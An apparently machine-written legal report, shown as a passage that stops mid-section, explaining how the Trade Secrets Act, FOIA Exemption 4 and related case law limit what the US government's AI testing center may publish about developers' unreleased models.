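# Trade secret and confidentiality law as a limit on publishing government AI test results

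## What the government holds after testing an unreleased model

The United States government tests advanced AI models, often before their developers release them. It learns things from these tests that outsiders do not know, such as how well an unfinished model can break into a computer network or how much it could help someone working with a dangerous virus. Whether officials can publish such findings depends partly on national security secrecy and partly on the rules that protect business secrets. The rules on business secrets come from the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that binds federal employees; the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to government records; and the confidentiality terms that the developer and the government agree on.

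The government's main point of contact for this testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. It has since taken a third name, which is the title of its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. In this report, CAISI refers to the unit under all three names.

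CAISI's duties have stayed much the same since 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave CAISI the task of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may endanger national security, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's current page keeps this wording almost unchanged, with "SI" in place of "AI". According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The story also said that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, though NIST still lists new CAISI guidance documents.

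### Testing by agreement

Developers take part voluntarily. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the first agreements, from August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that set out how the institute would get access to their major new models before and after public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, bringing the total to five labs, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

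Because testing is voluntary, an AI developer that disliked what CAISI published could, at least in principle, decline to hand over its next model. Officials presumably consider this when deciding what to publish, apart from any legal limits. By contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars and shares the data with the public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August.

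Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST confirmed in May 2026. The safeguards in a public model make it refuse requests such as writing an attack on a bank's servers. A tester who meets only refusals learns that the safeguards work on that day against those requests, but learns little about what the model could do for somebody who got around them, which is why developers supply the other versions. The government can therefore hold findings about a version of a model that the public will never use. A developer might fairly complain that such findings, badly explained, would mislead people about the product on sale, but the same findings are also the best evidence of how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed.

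Two published accounts from late 2024 show how a test runs. CAISI, then called US AISI, wrote both with the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, now the AI Security Institute). One covers an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), and the other covers OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both models are long out of date, but the institutes described their procedure in detail.

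Staff first tried the tests on a small development set of tasks and fixed faults in their own prompts and software. They then ran the full set, reviewed the results and wrote them up. Some faults remained after the full run on o1, so staff repaired what they could and ran everything again. On many tasks the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, the model proposed an action, and the software carried out that action inside a sealed-off virtual computer and sent back the result. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of turns. The institutes shared their initial findings with each developer before the model's release.

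Besides the final report, a procedure like this leaves behind abandoned early runs, transcripts, correspondence with the developer and records of internal debates about how to interpret the results. Copies may be in several places, because evaluators from across the government can take part in CAISI's tests. They give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST.

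### Four kinds of record

A test file contains four kinds of material: developer submissions, recorded model outputs, scores and analysis, and official judgements. These differ in who made them and in how directly they derive from what the developer supplied.

Submitted material is whatever the developer hands over, such as the model itself, technical descriptions of it and the developer's own test data. In the cyber test of o1, the main item was an early version of the model that lacked the full set of safeguards OpenAI planned for release. In a biology test, it might be the developer's unpublished trial of whether the model helps beginners with laboratory work. The government can test a model without holding a copy of it. Testers can send prompts and receive answers over a connection to the developer's computers, while the model's weights (the very large set of numbers that training produces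 and that determine how the model responds) stay with the developer. The government may then keep only documents about the model.

Recorded model outputs, or transcripts, contain what the model wrote in answer to the testers, including the commands it issued. In the US part of the o1 cyber test, staff ran the model ten times on each of 40 hacking challenges and stopped each attempt at 100 messages, so this part of the test alone could produce up to 40,000 messages. Specialists from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency then reviewed transcripts alongside CAISI's experts. A biology transcript might show the model using software tools, step by step, to answer a question about a DNA sequence.

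Transcripts can be sensitive for two unrelated reasons, public safety and business secrecy. A working attack or a laboratory protocol may be dangerous no matter who reads it. US AISI and UK AISI also explained that the output of most of the models in the Claude test began with a "chain of thought", a passage in which the model reasons about what to do next. A competitor who read enough of those passages might learn something about how the developer had trained the model. An official who wants to withhold a transcript should be able to say which of the two reasons applies.

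The government produces the scores and analysis itself from the model's outputs. US AISI and UK AISI reported that o1 solved 45% of the 40 hacking challenges in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. The Claude test compared the model with human experts on biology questions. With software tools, Claude did better than the experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Without tools, it did significantly worse than they did in every category the US testers used except reading data tables in biology papers. UK AISI also tested Claude's biological abilities but did not publish its findings.

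Government analysis can also include remarks that a developer would rather not see published. Government testers observed that the early, unreleased version of o1 had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, and they had to work around both problems. On the same page, the institutes state that this version lacked its full set of safeguards, which they presumably learned from OpenAI. Submitted material and government analysis can therefore appear a few lines apart in one document, so anyone preparing a test file for publication has to sort it sentence by sentence.

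Official judgements are the conclusions that officials draw about danger. UK AISI and CAISI gave one about cyber attacks in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. They tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network, which they estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. They concluded that the model "is capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", provided that somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

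The score here is one in ten. Extending that result from a simulation to real companies' networks is a judgement, and someone else with the same transcripts might not make it. The institutes themselves listed reasons for caution: the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

A judgement in biology could be that a model passes the threshold at which it gives a novice serious help towards a biological weapon. Such a judgement depends on uplift, which is how much more people can do with the AI than without it. The government is still settling how to measure uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft guide from CAISI to public comment on November 24, 2026. In both of the 2024 reports on unreleased American models, the institutes made no overall judgement and warned readers not to take the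 results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate for release.

### Business secrets and the Freedom of Information Act

A trade secret is, loosely, commercially valuable information that a business uses and keeps secret. American courts use a broad and a narrow definition, according to *Exemption 4*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' guide for people who request government records. Under the broad definition, almost any information can qualify if a business uses it and gains an advantage over competitors who lack it. Under the narrow one, the secret must be something like a formula or a process for making a product, and it must result from innovation or substantial effort. A developer's recipe for training a model would be a natural candidate under either definition, but it stops being a trade secret once the developer makes it public.

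Confidential commercial information is a wider class that covers business information the owner keeps private, whether or not it relates to how the product is made. Standard examples are prices, sales volumes, suppliers and customer lists. For an AI developer, it might also include a model's planned release date or its scores on internal tests. These are not methods for building anything, so they don't fit comfortably under the narrower definition of a trade secret, but a company could have good commercial reasons to keep them all private.

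Under FOIA, anyone may request records from a federal agency without giving a reason, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Some exemptions protect classified information, certain internal deliberations and personal privacy. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from an outside source. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest wherever it can reasonably separate the two. A request for a test report may therefore produce a document with passages blacked out.

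FOIA covers only records that an agency already has. A requester could ask for a memo in which CAISI concludes that a model is dangerous, if one exists, but could not use FOIA to make CAISI reach a conclusion. FOIA sets a minimum for disclosure, and an agency can also publish a technical report without a request, as the two institutes did in 2024.

### Must, may and forbidden

Each item in a test file raises three separate questions: whether the agency must release it, whether it may, and whether any law forbids it to. People easily confuse these because a refusal looks the same from outside whatever the reason for it.

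FOIA determines whether an agency has a duty to release material. An exemption only removes that duty. Under Exemption 4, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press puts it, an agency "may withhold" the material. A prohibition on release has to come from another source, such as the Trade Secrets Act or the rules on classified information, and an access agreement can add a contractual promise. Where the law neither requires release nor bars it and no such promise applies, officials can choose whether to publish, and they can fairly be criticized for their choice.

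Suppose a CAISI scientist writes a memo urging the director to use harder hacking tasks in the center's next round of tests. The memo contains nothing classified and nothing that came from a developer. If a journalist requests it before the director has decided, CAISI can probably refuse, because internal discussion of this sort is exempt from compulsory release. But the director could also lawfully post the memo on the center's website.

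If the journalist requests a developer's confidential account of how it trained its model instead of the memo, CAISI can again refuse, this time under Exemption 4. The refusal letter might differ only in the exemption number it cites, but the director's legal position is very different, because posting this document without legal authority could be a crime under the Trade Secrets Act.

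## The Trade Secrets Act and what "authorized by law" means

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain business information "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". Most of the argument over the Act concerns the phrase "authorized by law". An agency may publish business secrets if it can find or create that authority, and otherwise must keep them confidential.

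Congress combined three older statutes to form the Act in 1948, according to the notes in *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a copy of the text kept by TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University. One dealt with taxes, one with customs duties and one with the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

### The elements of the crime

The Act binds every officer and employee of the United States, including CAISI's director and scientists and staff at other agencies who review transcripts with them. It also covers a few people outside the ordinary workforce, such as private-sector employees formally assigned to an agency and people acting for the Federal Housing Finance Agency. It does not name contractors in general. Congress added the housing regulator's representatives in 1992 so that its consultants would face the same penalties as employees, according to the Justice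 Department's *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999), a formal legal opinion. If those consultants needed a special clause, the Act probably doesn't cover a company that runs tests for CAISI under contract, though the contract itself may forbid disclosure. The Act also doesn't cover the staff of UK AISI, who work for a different government.

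The employee must have learned the information on the job, through an examination or investigation by the agency, or from a report or record filed with the agency. The Act treats information the same whether a company had to hand it over or volunteered it. A developer that voluntarily lets CAISI test a model therefore gets the same protection as a bank that answers a compulsory demand.

The Trade Secrets Act covers information that "concerns or relates to" a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work or apparatus, or to its identity, confidential statistical data, or the amount or source of its income, profits, losses or spending. A developer's method of training a model is plainly a process, and its unpublished revenue is plainly income. Because the information need only concern or relate to one of these subjects, a CAISI employee's summary of the training method could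 qualify as well as the developer's own document. It is less clear whether the Act also covers scores that government testers produced themselves.

Read literally, the list would make it a crime to mention a company's name. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, avoided that result in United States v. Wallington (1989) by limiting the Act to confidential information. According to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived entry in the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, the government must therefore prove that the defendant was a federal employee, disclosed confidential information, and knew that official policy, a regulation or a law forbade its disclosure. A CAISI scientist who published a figure honestly believing that the agency's policy allowed it would have a good defense.

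Disclosure means that the employee "publishes, divulges, discloses, or makes known" the information, whether in a remark to one journalist or in a report on a public website.

The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the offender "shall be removed from office or employment". Removal is mandatory, and for a career scientist it might be the worst of the penalties. Until 1996 the largest fine was $1,000. Congress then tied it to the general schedule of federal fines, which allows up to $100,000 against an individual for an offense of this grade.

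### Chrysler v. Brown

The Supreme Court explained how the Act fits with FOIA in its unanimous decision in Chrysler Corp. v. Brown (1979, reprinted by FindLaw). A presidential order required government contractors such as Chrysler to offer equal employment opportunity, and Chrysler filed workforce reports with the Defense Logistics Agency to show compliance. In May 1975 the agency told Chrysler that outsiders had made a FOIA request for the affirmative-action plan of its assembly plant in Newark, Delaware, and for a report of a government investigation into a complaint about the plant. The agency decided to release both documents over Chrysler's objection, and Chrysler sued on the day they were due to be released.

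The trial judge found that some of the material, which listed job titles and the number of people in each, fell within Exemption 4, and ruled that the agency had to withhold it. The appeals court disagreed because Labor Department regulations allowed the release of such records even when they were exempt under FOIA. In its view, a release permitted by those regulations was "authorized by law" under the Trade Secrets Act.

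Chrysler first argued that FOIA itself forbade the release, because exempt information had to stay secret. The Court held instead that an exemption only removes the duty to release. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the Court, found the best evidence in FOIA's remedies, which let judges order an agency to stop withholding records but not to stop releasing them. Congressman Moss, who sponsored FOIA in the House, had also described the exemptions as showing which documents "may be withheld".

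Chrysler also claimed a right to sue under the Trade Secrets Act. The Court rejected that too, because the Act is a criminal statute and leaves enforcement to prosecutors. But the Administrative Procedure Act lets anyone harmed by an agency's action ask a court to review it, and the court can set the action aside if it breaks the law. A company can therefore sue under the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge a disclosure that the Trade Secrets Act forbids, which is the basis of the reverse-FOIA suit.

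As a fallback, the government argued that the Act was aimed at leaks by individual employees and did not bind agency heads acting officially. The history gives this argument some support. The Act derives from an 1864 tax statute, passed when revenue agents could enter any business and examine its books, and members of Congress worried about careless or corrupt agents. The Court still rejected the argument, because it would make any disclosure lawful once an agency head approved it. So an order from the Secretary of Commerce to publish a developer's secrets would not by itself protect the people at CAISI who carried it out.

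The Court held that a regulation can authorize disclosure "by law" if it has the same binding force as a statute, rejecting Chrysler's argument that the phrase "authorized by law" excludes regulations altogether. To have that force, the regulation must affect people's rights and obligations, Congress must have granted the agency the power to make it, and the agency must have followed the required procedure.

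The Labor Department's regulations did affect rights, but they failed the other two conditions. The department cited the presidential order on equal employment as its authority. The Court examined the statutes that might support the order, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and a 1949 law on government purchasing, and found no sign that Congress was thinking about publishing business secrets when it passed any of them. If every statute that lets an agency collect information also let it publish that information, the Trade Secrets Act would forbid very little. The department could not rely on FOIA either, because FOIA's disclosure requirements do not cover exempt material, or on the so-called housekeeping statute, which lets department heads manage their own records. The department had also issued the regulations without first publishing a proposal for comment.

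The Court asked whether a judge could reasonably conclude that the grant of power "contemplates the regulations issued". Lawyers call this the nexus test. Congress does not have to mention trade secrets by name to meet it.

CAISI's origins look similar to those of the Labor Department's program. An executive order led to the original institute, and a statement by the Secretary of Commerce set out its current duties. Under Chrysler, neither document can authorize publishing business secrets unless it is based on an act of Congress.

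### CNA v. Donovan

In a footnote, the Court left open whether the Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4 cover the same information. If the Act covered less, agencies could choose whether to withhold or publish confidential business information that fell only under Exemption 4.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many of the cases against federal agencies, closed most of that band in CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan in 1987. The facts resembled Chrysler's. In April 1977, a group called Women Employed requested workforce reports that three affiliated insurance companies had filed as government contractors. The insurers objected, at one point submitting a five-volume index.

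Government lawyers argued that Congress had only meant to combine three old statutes, so the Trade Secrets Act should cover no more than those three had together. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the history and disagreed. It held that the Act is "at least co-extensive" with Exemption 4, according to the Justice Department's 1988 Supreme Court brief, *CNA Financial Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Ann McLaughlin, Secretary of Labor*. The court added that, without a regulation that validly authorized disclosure, the Act prohibited the Labor Department from releasing anything in the reports that fell within the exemption.

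When the Trade Secrets Act covers the same material as Exemption 4, an agency cannot choose to release that material unless it has some other legal authority to publish it. In *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. Sheila E. Widnall*, a 1995 case about an Air Force contractor, the D.C. Circuit concluded that if a company shows that its material falls within Exemption 4, the government may not release it. In a later dispute between the same company and the Air Force, the court repeated that the Act is "at least coextensive" with Exemption 4.

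If CAISI finds that a developer's document is exempt confidential business information, its officials usually may not publish it. CAISI could not then decide whether to publish the document on policy grounds, as it could with an internal memo.

The insurers lost because the Labor Department had found that release would not cause them substantial competitive harm, which was the test at the time. The reports were therefore not exempt, and the department could release them. The court did not need to say what would have happened to exempt material, which makes that part of the ruling weaker. The Justice Department made this point in its brief and added that the government had more reason than the insurers to complain about the broad reading. The Supreme Court declined to take the case. The Seventh Circuit has suggested a different interpretation of how the two provisions relate, so the question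 is not quite settled nationally. Still, the D.C. Circuit has followed its own reading for decades, and a cautious agency lawyer would assume that it applies.

The insurers also argued that the whole Trade Secrets Act fell under FOIA's Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute specifically requires an agency to withhold. The Justice Department's *FOIA Update* (1987) reported that the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument too. To qualify, a statute must either leave the agency no discretion or set particular criteria for withholding or name particular types of material. The Act met neither condition, because it lets agencies authorize disclosure by regulation, gives them no guidance on when to do so, and covers a range of material that the court called "oceanic". If the court had accepted the argument, companies could have used the Act to resist FOIA requests without showing that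 their information met the terms of Exemption 4.

A record could in theory fall outside Exemption 4 but still come within the Act's wording. In Chrysler, the Supreme Court suggested that FOIA's requirement to release the record might then count as authorization by law. The Court thought this problem would seldom arise because the two provisions use such similar language.

### How much authority agencies already have

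Many people describe the Trade Secrets Act without accounting for the words "authorized by law." *Christopher Morten* (2022), a post on the law blog Written Description, reports the prevailing view that agencies generally cannot disclose secrets that companies gave them in confidence. The Government Accountability Office wrote in 2020 that federal laws generally prohibit such disclosure. The Federal Aviation Administration took the same position after two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, when it declined to release technical details of the plane's flight control system.

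Morten (2023), of Columbia Law School, argues in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* that this is a mistake and that most major regulators can lawfully publish even genuine trade secrets. In Morten's view, the real limit is each agency's enabling statute, the law in which Congress sets out its powers. Some of these statutes forbid the agency to publish trade secrets, including those of the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Morten finds no such general ban in the statutes of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Federal Aviation Administration or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. An agency without such a ban can issue a regulation that authorizes disclosure, and the Trade Secrets Act then no longer prohibits that disclosure.

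Several agencies have written rules to disclose information that companies treat as secret. A 1978 rule lets the EPA reveal secret pesticide formulas at public hearings. In 2001 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to publish safety data on gene therapies, relying only on its general power to make regulations for enforcing the food and drug laws. Since 2017 a federal rule has required companies to report the results of trials of unapproved drugs to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database. Drug companies objected that publication would violate the Trade Secrets Act. The Department of Health and Human Services and the National Institutes of Health replied that Congress had authorized it in a 2007 statute.

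These examples show that the Trade Secrets Act sometimes allows disclosure, contrary to the conventional view. The Act makes an exception for disclosures "authorized by law," and the Supreme Court has held that a valid regulation can provide that authorization. At least one large program relies on that exception to publish potentially secret information. An official who tells the public only that the Act forbids disclosure leaves out the exception.

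Morten seems to go too far in the other direction by treating disclosure as the default, so that an agency may publish unless its enabling statute forbids it. That is hard to reconcile with CNA, where the D.C. Circuit treated secrecy as the default for exempt business information until somebody with power to make law deliberately chooses disclosure. It also fits poorly with Chrysler, where the Labor Department lost even though the Court identified no ban on publication in the statutes behind its program. Those statutes gave no sign that Congress had contemplated publication. Morten accepts that an authorizing regulation may be needed and calls the nexus test relaxed and permissive. The D.C. Circuit has indeed held since Chrysler that Congress need not mention trade secrets expressly. But an agency would take a real risk by publishing if its statute were silent on disclosure.

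The precedents are also weaker than they first appear. Morten believes that the EPA has never used its rule to publish pesticide data directly, which may be why nobody has challenged the rule in court. The FDA withdrew its proposal. ClinicalTrials.gov is the strongest precedent, but Congress had legislated for a public database of trials. In Morten's opening example, the FDA told the public how the layout of a drug company's factory had led to deadly contamination of an antibiotic. That happened in 1941, seven years before Congress passed the present Trade Secrets Act.

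Morten found only one case since 1979 in which a court relied on the Act to stop an agency from publishing alleged trade secrets on its own initiative. The Navy wanted to show rival bidders a contractor's drawings of a device for launching fighter planes from aircraft carriers, and the Ninth Circuit held that the Navy's own regulations did not authorize the disclosure. This record is encouraging for agencies, though it may partly reflect how seldom they try to publish such information. Companies have won more often when an agency was answering a FOIA request, but Morten thinks some of those courts confused Exemption 4 with the separate question of legal authority.

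The outcome of the dispute therefore depends on particular statutes, as Written Description's *Morten Follow-Up* (2022) also stressed. Morten wrote about regulators, which can usually demand information from the companies they oversee. But CAISI tests models by agreement, and NIST is not among the agencies whose statutes Morten classifies.

### What NIST's statutes allow

NIST's founding statute, passed in 1901 and much amended since, authorizes it to compile and publish technical data that it produces or obtains from other sources. The data must be important to science, industry or the public and not available elsewhere. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 also directs NIST to support measurement research, technical standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI, and to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

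A lawyer in favor of publication would start with NIST's founding statute, which names publication as one of the agency's activities. The Court found no such provision in the statutes behind the Labor Department's program. The lawyer would argue that test results are technical data produced by NIST's work, and that results on an unreleased model are important to the public and by definition unavailable elsewhere. The lawyer could also cite the Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981), a legal opinion about Commerce Department records, which concluded that disclosure need only be "authorized in a general way by law". Under that standard, Congress did not have to foresee AI testing in particular.

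A lawyer for a developer would answer that Congress had measurements in mind, such as the properties of a metal or the accuracy of an instrument. NIST can use a power to publish scientific data without disclosing business secrets, so the power does not imply a decision to override secrecy. The AI provisions provide even less support for disclosure, since NIST can write standards and guidelines without revealing what it learned about one company's model. The 1981 opinion is also weaker support than it appears, because the Justice Department was considering the transfer of records to other federal agencies, which would have to keep them confidential. The same opinion describes a statute that expressly let the Secretary of Commerce release confidential export-licensing information after deciding that release was in the national interest. NIST's publication power contains no comparable reference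 to confidential material.

A court seems more likely to accept the developer's reading for material a company submitted, such as a description of how it trained its model. The argument for publication is stronger for scores and analysis, which look much more like data that NIST's own work produced. In either case, an official who publishes relying only on the founding statute's general wording is exposed to a lawsuit. A regulation would help if the department first invited public comment and tied the rule to NIST's publication power. A court would then have a deliberate choice to review, though it could still find that Congress never granted the power to make that choice.

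### Sharing between agencies

The government has much more freedom to share business secrets internally than to publish them. In its 1999 opinion, the Justice Department concluded that the office then supervising the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could share confidential information about them with other financial regulators.

Some judges had already doubted that the Trade Secrets Act applies to transfers within the government. The Eighth Circuit wrote in 1979 that Congress seemed to have meant the Act to cover only public disclosure. The Justice Department found these opinions persuasive but did not decide the question, because it thought the office had legal authority in any case. No statute expressly gave that authority, so the department inferred it from the office's broad powers to do what it found necessary and from provisions that let it borrow staff and information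 from other agencies. The department assumed that the recipients would keep the information confidential, and noted that the Trade Secrets Act would bind them as well.

The department concluded that the housing office could not rely on the Paperwork Reduction Act, which would have been easier. The Act expressly lets agencies share what they collect, but for present purposes it covers only identical questions put to ten or more people or companies, and the housing office supervised two companies. CAISI had agreements with five developers in May 2026, so it may well face the same obstacle and have to rely on implied authority too.

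On this reasoning, CAISI can probably give a developer's confidential documents to the National Security Agency or other members of the TRAINS Taskforce for official work. Congress can get them too, because the 1981 opinion lists requests from congressional committees acting within their jurisdiction as a recognized source of authority. The 1999 opinion does not cover foreign governments, so CAISI would need another basis for giving the documents to UK AISI, most simply the developer's consent.

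### How often the government prosecutes

Prosecutions are rare. TRAC counted two in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, based on figures available in August. Morten reports that apparently no one has been imprisoned or removed from office for a violation since 1948.

After Chrysler, officials risked committing a crime if they misjudged an exemption and released information under FOIA. Under the Justice Department's archived manual, prosecutors are not to use the Trade Secrets Act against employees who released information in a good-faith effort to comply with FOIA, though they may still bring charges under other laws, such as those against theft of government information. This policy would reassure a records officer at CAISI who mistakenly releases protected information in response to a request. It would be less reassuring to a scientist who publishes a report that nobody requested,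 because the scientist is not trying to comply with FOIA.

A civil suit is a more realistic threat than prosecution. A developer can ask a court to block publication without a prosecutor's help and without proving that anyone at CAISI knowingly broke the law.

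## FOIA Exemption 4 after Argus Leader

Exemption 4 determines what an agency may refuse to give a FOIA requester. Under CNA, it also largely determines what the Trade Secrets Act forbids the agency to release. Apart from trade secrets, commercial information that a company gave the government usually qualifies only if it is "confidential", which Congress did not define. From 1974, most courts required some proof that disclosure would do harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that requirement in Argus Leader in 2019.

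### The older harm test

The harm requirement came from the D.C. Circuit's decision in National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton (1974). The association had asked for audits and other financial records that the National Park Service required its concessioners, the businesses operating inside the parks, to file. The concessioners did not normally publish these records, but the court did not think that was enough to make them confidential. Disclosure also had to be likely either to make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in the future or to cause substantial harm to the supplier's competitive position. Since the concessioners had to file their records anyway, the government would presumably keep receiving them. The case therefore depended on whether disclosure was likely to cause competitive harm, and the court sent it back for more evidence.

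In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration* (1983), a case about test data on eye implants, the D.C. Circuit limited competitive harm to harm caused by competitors using the information. It excluded damage from unhappy customers or from "embarrassing publicity" about, for instance, violations of safety laws.

The court made an exception for voluntary submissions in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose members included every operator of a US nuclear plant. INPO gathered candid comments from plant employees and compiled reports on safety problems, which it gave to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on the condition that the NRC would not share them without INPO's consent. Critical Mass, an advocacy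 group, requested the reports in 1984, and the NRC refused.

Eight years later the full D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. It kept the harm test for information that companies had to provide, but held that information a company volunteered was confidential if the company would not customarily make that kind of information public. The NRC's power to demand the same information from the plants it licensed did not change the outcome.

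Of the older cases, this one is closest to CAISI's situation because an industry was giving safety information to a federal agency by agreement. According to *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, the NRC had decided about 12 times in two years not to issue its own notice of a potential safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry. INPO's reports, unlike the NRC's notices, were not public, so plant operators learned of problems that the public might never hear about.

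### The food-stamp case

The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture which stores accepted food stamps and how much each store had redeemed per year from 2005 to 2010. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the amounts. At a two-day trial, the department's witnesses testified that grocery chains use models of consumer behavior to choose new locations, and that these models work much better with a rival's actual sales than with estimates. The judge accepted that disclosure could do some competitive harm, but was not convinced that the harm would be substantial, and ordered the department to release the figures.

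The department chose not to appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade association, took up the case. It lost in the Eighth Circuit but won 6–3 in the Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, began with the ordinary meaning of "confidential" in 1966, when Congress enacted FOIA. Dictionaries of the period defined it as private or secret, with no mention of competitive harm. Gorsuch criticized the D.C. Circuit for drawing its test from legislative history, especially congressional testimony about a different bill that never became law. The majority also rejected the newspaper's argument that courts should interpret FOIA's exemptions narrowly, saying that an exemption deserves a "fair reading", like the rest of a statute.

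The Court drew two possible conditions for confidentiality from dictionary definitions. The first is that the owner customarily keeps the information private or closely held, and the second is that whoever receives it gives some assurance of secrecy. The majority held that the first condition is always required, because information can hardly be confidential if its owner shares it freely. It left open whether the government must also have given an assurance. The grocers would have won under either rule, because the Department of Agriculture had long promised to keep their figures private.

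Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, dissented in part. He agreed that the old test was too demanding, because it counted only harm from competitors and led to long disputes about how competitive a market was. National Parks itself had required days of hearings, a second appeal and another remand to examine the competition facing two concessioners. But he would still have required proof that disclosure would cause "genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests". He pointed out that people file FOIA requests only for information that is not already public, so a company's secrecy cannot be a sufficient reason to withhold it.

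Argus Leader probably changed less for developers that work with CAISI than its reputation suggests. The D.C. Circuit had protected voluntary submissions without proof of harm since Critical Mass in 1992. Argus Leader mainly helped companies that must file information with a regulator. It would matter more to AI developers if Congress made testing compulsory, because their submissions would keep a level of protection that the older law gave only to voluntary submissions.

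### Applying the test to a developer's documents

The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide* has three questions that agencies can use to apply the ruling and determine whether commercial or financial information is confidential. Suppose a developer gives CAISI a description of how it trained a model, the results of its own biology tests and an account of its safeguards, and a journalist requests all three documents.

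CAISI would start by asking whether the developer customarily keeps this information private. Courts have looked at whether a company restricts access internally, marks its documents as confidential and makes people sign confidentiality agreements, according to the Department of Justice's longer guide to FOIA. Information can stay protected even if some outsiders see it. *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the department's 2019 guidance, relies on an earlier Supreme Court case about FBI sources, which held that people can speak in confidence even if they expect a limited number of others to learn what they said. The developer could therefore show its biology results to a few outside testers who had promised secrecy. It could not claim confidentiality for results it had already published. In a 2021 case, a federal judge rejected a similar claim about a business's street address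 because the address appeared on the business's own website.

Courts expect evidence that a company keeps the information private. One judge in Washington, D.C., refused in 2021 to rely on companies' objections because nearly all of them were unsworn, and another held in 2022 that an agency's impression of how an industry viewed the information was not enough. The Department of Justice asks for less, telling agencies that they can often decide this from their own knowledge or from the records themselves. CAISI would be safer with a sworn statement from the developer explaining who can see each document and why.

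If the developer keeps the information private, CAISI would next ask whether the government gave an assurance of confidentiality when it received the documents. An express assurance can come from a letter, a notice on the agency's website or a regulation, and an access agreement could also contain one. An assurance can also be implied, for example by an agency's long history of protecting similar records. The information is confidential if the developer keeps it private and the government gave either kind of assurance.

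Without an assurance of confidentiality, CAISI would ask whether anything at the time of submission indicated that the government would publish the information. If nothing did, the information is still confidential. A developer that had some warning of publication loses protection, although the Department of Justice allows for unspecified "countervailing factors".

On these questions, the training description and the unpublished biology results would almost certainly be confidential. So would the account of the safeguards, except for what the developer had already made public. CAISI could change that result by announcing, before it received the documents, that it planned to publish. A later announcement probably would not change it, because the questions concern what the developer could expect when it handed the documents over.

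### Promises and warnings

Lower courts disagree on whether the government must have given an assurance of confidentiality. The Department of Justice reports that federal trial judges in Washington, D.C., treat the lack of an assurance as just one factor. One of them wrote in 2022 that the D.C. Circuit does not require an assurance at all. Other judges have avoided the question by assuming that one is required and then finding it. A California court found an implied assurance to defense contractors in 2019. In a 2021 case about a bank under an independent monitor, the judge found an express assurance in the monitor's agreement, which stated that the reports "shall remain non-public".

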